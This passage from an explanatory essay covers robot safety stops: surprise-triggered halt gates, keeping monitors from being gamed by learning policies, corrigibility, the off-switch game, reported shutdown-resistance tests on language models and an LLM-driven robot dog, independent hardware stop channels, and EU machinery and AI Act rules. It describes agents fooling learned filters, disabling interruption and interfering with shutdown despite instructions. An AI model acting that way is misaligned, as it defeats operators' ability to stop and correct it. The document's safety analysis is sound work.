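| Error rate | Success with needless stops | Success with missed stops |
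|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 80% | 92% | 99% |
| 95% | 85% | 97% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |

Missed stops hardly affected learning, because the run continued and the supervisor usually had other chances to stop the spacecraft, whereas needless stops removed the rest of the run. A higher stopping threshold may therefore be better for learning alone. This conflicts with the case for a low threshold when an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

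Stops can also speed up learning. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) ended training runs whenever the agent entered a state that an expert rarely visited. When they turned half the states in a small grid world into stops, the agent learned much faster, and its final performance was only slightly worse. They also proved that if an expert's chances of visiting each stop state add up to ξ, and a run has H steps worth at most 1 point each, the best policy under the stops scores at most ξH points less than the expert. With ξ = 0.02 and H = 100, that is a loss of at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

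These results are compatible because stopping helps when the robot has no need to go further, but hurts when it must go further to finish the task. The states an expert visits are a reasonable guide to which states the robot needs, but prediction error isn't, because a necessary state can also be unfamiliar. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that in some highly uncertain situations, letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent help from a person. To give the model the missing data about the tablecloth, an engineer could move the arm across it by hand, or let the arm continue at 0.02 m/s with a strict force limit. Either option would keep the gate in place at full speed.

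### The dark room

The designers might try to prevent halts by penalizing the arm for surprise. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and each unit of surprise subtracts 0.05. A delivery that involves 30 units of surprise is then worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Standing still beside a blank wall is worth 0, so the arm stays there. This is an example of the *dark-room objection*, the old worry that an agent trying to avoid surprise would stay in a dark, unchanging room.

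Defenders of surprise minimisation reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. A person who expects to eat and meet friends would find life in a dark room very surprising. Suppose the arm's model gives a 0.95 probability that the mug will be on the coaster at the end of the run. An empty coaster has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, and a delivered mug only 0.07. If the trip adds less than about 4.2 bits, delivering the coffee is less surprising overall than leaving the coaster empty.

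The reply works as long as the expectation stays fixed. If the model learns from the arm's own runs, and the arm stands still in most of them, the model comes to expect an empty coaster, and delivery becomes the surprising outcome. The designers therefore have to keep learning from changing the expectation, which makes it a task reward in another form. Lowering the penalty for surprise would be simpler. At 0.02 per unit of surprise, the delivery is worth 0.4, which gives the arm a reason to move.

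A robot with an ordinary stop gate can have a milder version of this problem. Ainsworth and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a cluttered room and stops whenever it leaves the places an expert visits. The starting point is one of those places, so the robot can stay there for the whole run without triggering a stop. Their remedy is to use a separate set of permitted places for each time step. The robot can then stand at the start for the first few steps, but staying longer ends the run and any further reward. In effect, the monitor checks that the robot is moving, using a standard that the robot's own behaviour can't change.

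### Keeping the gate honest

A policy that learns under a gate may gradually make the gate less effective, even if nobody intended it. Three precautions help prevent this.

One option is to keep the threshold fixed during training. Suppose the gate closes at z = 4 and recalculates the normal spread of errors from recent runs. The spread starts at 0.5 N, so a 2 N push closes the gate. If the arm learns a shakier way of moving that doubles the spread to 1 N, the same push gives z = 2 and the arm continues. The threshold therefore has to be fixed in newtons. The model that supplies the predictions has to stay fixed too, because a model that keeps learning can come to predict the hazard. Engineers can still update both between rounds of training, after checking the new version on recordings of real collisions.

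Another precaution is to train the monitor separately from the policy, so that the policy's reward can't influence when the monitor raises an alarm. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) applies this idea to the stopping movement. It trains a stop policy once for each type of robot, with stops at random moments and no information about the robot's task.

Some recent systems do the opposite to save people's time. *UniIntervene* (2026) builds the decision to intervene into the learning system, whose objective includes a penalty for each human intervention. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the part that intervenes learns alongside the policy, though a person can still take over as an outside safeguard. This may be a good way to get a robot out of unproductive attempts, but it would be risky for a safety gate, because training could reduce the number of halts whenever halting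 is penalized more than the harms included in the reward.

A policy can still learn to exploit a monitor that was trained separately. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. A policy that trains against the same monitor for millions of steps has many chances to find cases the monitor misses. Engineers should therefore also test the policy with a second monitor that wasn't used in training.

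People should also review a log that records, for each halt, the sensor readings, the prediction, the command the gate blocked, and how the halt ended. Suppose halts fall from 40 to 10 per 1,000 deliveries. The arm may have become more careful, its monitor may have become less sensitive, or the arm may have found a route where the monitor works badly. Running the original monitor on the new recordings helps separate these explanations. If it would have halted the arm 40 times, the monitor has changed. If it would also have halted the arm 10 times, the reviewers should check where the arm now travels and what its sensors can detect there.

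A log of halts doesn't show which hazards the gate missed, so the reviewers also need to stage some, for instance by pushing the arm with a known force at random moments. If the gate closes in all 59 of 59 tests, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 such pushes. They should repeat the tests after each round of training, since the policy may have learned to move in ways that make the same push harder to detect.

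## Stopping oneself and letting others stop you

Halting in all 59 staged pushes shows that a mug arm can stop itself, but it is no evidence that the arm will stop when somebody presses the button. The two abilities rely on different parts of the machine, and a robot can have either without the other.

| | People can stop it | People can't reliably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Halts itself | A factory arm with a force limit and an emergency button | A mug arm whose surprise gate also cancels a person's stop when the error falls |
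| Doesn't halt itself | An escalator that keeps running with a rider caught in it until somebody presses the button | The A2C agent in the off-switch test, which had no monitor and learned to disable the interruption |

A programmer could build the faulty mug arm by accident, for instance by letting the button and the surprise gate set the same "halted" flag. When the prediction error falls, the gate clears the flag, and the arm starts moving even though nobody has released the button.

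*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. An escalator that detected the trapped rider and stopped itself might have saved him.

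### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* means accepting correction in general, not just a halt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for it in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

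A mug arm with a good emergency button meets only part of the first condition. People can halt it, but it might still choose routes where the operator can't see it, or keep working without reporting that the button's cable has come loose. None of the conditions requires the arm to halt on surprise, so a fully corrigible arm with no monitor of its own could crush a hand if nobody told it to stop.

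The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower test, under which the machine must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for robots too. A mug-handling arm that detects worn brakes should call somebody to switch it off, which is different from jerking its wrist to end a long task early.

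### The off-switch game

A robot that could disable its off switch may still have a reason to leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the mug arm finds a half-full mug on a desk and could clear it away. This is worth +10 to the person if they want it gone and −10 if they don't. The arm gives a probability of 0.6 to their wanting it gone. It has three options:

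- It can disable the switch and clear the mug away, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, leaving the switch working. A person who judges correctly lets it continue 60% of the time and switches it off otherwise, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the person's decision gives the arm new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in this game a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it does better whenever it is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

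The argument works only if the person's decision depends on what they want. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the arm would do better to disable the switch. A robot that learns about stops as if they were part of the environment has the same incentive.

Now let p be the arm's probability that the action is good, and let w be the chance that the person judges wrongly, whichever way the truth lies. Then

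acting = 10(2p − 1)

deferring = 10(p − w)

If p is at least 0.5, deferring is better only when w is less than 1 − p. The arm therefore defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Arm's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
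| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With a perfect judge, the benefit of deferring shrinks from 4 to 0.1 as the arm's confidence rises. With a judge who errs 5% of the time, an arm that is 99% confident would disable its switch. It would do so even if its confidence were badly mistaken, which is when people most need the switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from the signals they give. If the person is less than fully rational, the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

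Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot extremely unsure of what people want, because it would then be unable to pick out useful actions to propose.

The game also assumes that asking takes no time. If the time lost to each question lowers the person's payoff by 0.5, the arm at 99% confidence does better to act without asking, even if the person judges perfectly. A real robot may face many such small decisions in an hour.

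### When the robot and the person see different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. But a mug arm can feel a force at its wrist that nobody watching can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that in such cases a robot may do better not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

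In their example, an AI assistant has a program that should delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

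If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1, but the rule blocks the legacy program on version 1.0, where that program would have worked. If the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the assistant less information. The effect is simple only in extreme cases, such as when the person knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant can always defer without loss. So a live display of the mug arm's wrist force would help its operator make better decisions, but it wouldn't necessarily make the arm defer to the operator more.

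### Why a surprise gate doesn't supply this incentive

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what people want, whereas a surprise gate responds to errors in predicting sensor readings. An arm can predict every force on the half-full mug while remaining uncertain whether the mug's owner has finished, and it can misjudge the mug's weight even when it is certain that somebody wants coffee.

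Suppose the arm is 99% confident that it should continue, and an unexpected bump closes the gate and halts it. When the error falls and the gate reopens, the arm is still 99% confident, so the halt has given it no new reason to let a person stop it.

The two approaches also treat a press of the stop button differently. Suppose an arm is 90% confident that its action is good and knows that the person errs 5% of the time. If the person presses the button, the probability that the action is good falls to

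0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Continuing is now worth about −3.6, so the arm has a reason to stay off. A surprise monitor would register the press only if it was unexpected. If the person stops the arm every afternoon, a good world model learns to predict this and the surprise disappears, even though the person wants the arm to stop just as much as before.

Engineers could link the two by making the arm less confident about its goal after a surprise. If a bump lowered p from 0.99 to 0.6, the arm would gain from asking somebody what to do. This would be sensible, but engineers would have to build and test the link separately from the gate.

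### Evidence of resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, reports tests in which a large language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. When the model saw a person press the dog's shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it in the simulated trials.

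With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test shows that the behaviour can occur on a real robot but not how often to expect it.

There is much more data on language models without bodies. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording and position of the instruction made a large difference. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of trials at first. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction overrode all others lowered its rate to 2%.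 These models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The instructions may simply have been ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the researchers made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that it also vanished when the researchers told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves.

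Thorstad asks whether it is hard to design competent machines that people could shut down before an existential catastrophe, and argues that the existing evidence doesn't show that it is. The test by Schlatter and colleagues involved no significant harm, most of the persistent resistance to shutdown came from one model, and clearer instructions largely removed it.

Thorstad also disputes what follows from a theorem of Thornley's. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it keeps running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop can likewise change what a machine prefers, because it suggests that carrying on would do harm. The off-switch game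 relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since both work only if the machine cares what people want and thinks they may know better. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects machines not to care must argue for that separately.

Thorstad is also concerned that the remedies could make agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to resist a shutdown. Thorstad objects that a longer run is often more useful. A mug arm trained this way might have no reason to recharge its battery, even if recharging would let it deliver ten more coffees.

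For someone building a robot, the cause of the resistance matters less than the reliability of the stop. An arm that keeps pressing on a hand because of an ambiguous instruction does as much damage as one that resists shutdown to preserve itself. Even a 2% failure rate would be far too high, because a stop button pressed once a day would fail about every 50 days. The main safety functions of an industrial robot are usually required to have less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years.

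### A stop channel the policy can't influence

Engineers address this with a stop that works whatever the policy computes. Pressing the button signals a separate safety controller, which brakes the joints and cuts the power. The computer that runs the policy has no connection that would let it change the controller's settings, delay a stop or reset one. A stop wired this way into the robot dog's motor supply would not have depended on what the language model did.

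The separation has to be physical as well as electronic. If the mug arm can reach the button's cable, its policy can still influence the stop, perhaps by knocking the cable loose. The button and its wiring should be out of the arm's reach, and a broken cable should stop the arm.

The surprise gate can then be an extra layer. With g = 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, as before, the arm can combine its stops as

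g = g_person × g_scanner × g_surprise

Any of the three can stop the arm, and none can undo another's stop. When the prediction error falls, only g_surprise returns to 1, so the arm stays still if a person has pressed the button. This avoids the problem with the shared flag. The person's stop must also take priority in determining how the arm halts. If the surprise gate is holding the arm in place with its motors on, pressing the emergency button must still cut the power.

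The surprise gate reacts to a collision much faster than a person can, but a person can notice mistakes that don't trigger the gate, such as the arm turning on the stove unasked.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose the button's circuit fails in 1 of 10,000 emergencies and the surprise gate misses 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1 of 100,000 emergencies. If both run on a computer that freezes in 1 of 1,000 emergencies, they fail together at least that often, and the second layer adds almost no protection.

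Full separation is harder with a humanoid that must kneel before losing power, because kneeling needs working motors, sensors and balance control. Engineers can still keep the kneeling controller separate from the policy that chooses tasks, and prevent that policy from changing the controller.

A stop channel helps only if someone uses it. A robot controlled by a language model might tell its operator that everything is fine, or move out of sight. The operator therefore needs a view of the robot that the policy can't alter, such as a fixed camera with its own connection.

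### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires much of this. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks. Under the consolidated text of 29 May 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. The emergency stop must be available at all times, with exceptions such as hand-held machines and cases where it wouldn't reduce the risk. It may serve only as a backup to other safeguards.

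Several rules apply to robots that learn. A machine may not change its own safety settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. This would probably rule out a stop threshold that rises as the arm becomes shakier. If a machine's behaviour develops by itself, people must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. This requirement comes close to making one part of corrigibility a legal obligation.

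The law also requires autonomous mobile machines to be able to stop themselves and to let others stop them. Where relevant, such a machine must have a remote supervisory function that lets a person stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, and it can't operate while this function is inactive. It must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders.

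Under one of these rules, the supervisor may use the remote controls only while able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly. This makes sense for starting a machine, but read literally, it also covers stopping one. A supervisor whose video had failed wouldn't be allowed to stop the machine remotely and would have to rely on the machine's own safety functions.

The EU's AI Act has a separate stop requirement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system necessarily needs a stop button.

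This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law also removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add the relevant requirements from the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14 to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

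A mug arm sold for factory use in February 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping, but not yet the additions based on the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Who may order a stop

These laws cover the stop button in more detail than who may press it. Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a device, and that the law has to settle what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. He surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

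Perez also had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. This probably overstates how rarely people intervene in dangerous situations, because a stop that comes in time may leave no harm to report. In cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop. In such cases of informational, economic and societal harm, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. Robots therefore seem to need better stop channels more urgently than new legal powers, although both can be missing.

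Who may stop a machine should depend partly on the harm the stop could cause. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button, which saves time in an emergency, but an unnecessary stop can injure riders. If a café's mug arm stops safely, it makes sense to let any customer stop it. Anyone might be allowed to make a humanoid kneel, while only trained staff could cut its power. An order to stop a whole fleet of robotaxis needs even more care, since it could leave a hundred cars standing on overpasses.

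Perez warns that when AI agents are spread over many computers, stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. The same could happen if one language model controlled several robot arms. Stopping one arm would leave the others moving, and disconnecting the model might leave every arm carrying out its last command. Each arm therefore needs its own stop, and should halt safely if commands from the model stop arriving.

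Fewer people can be allowed to restart a robot than to stop it. The Machinery Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard, so a surprise gate may reopen without a person in harmless cases. But releasing an emergency stop must not itself restart the machine; it may only allow a restart. In the café, the customer who pressed the button might not know why the arm was moving strangely, so a member of staff should reset the button after checking under the arm.
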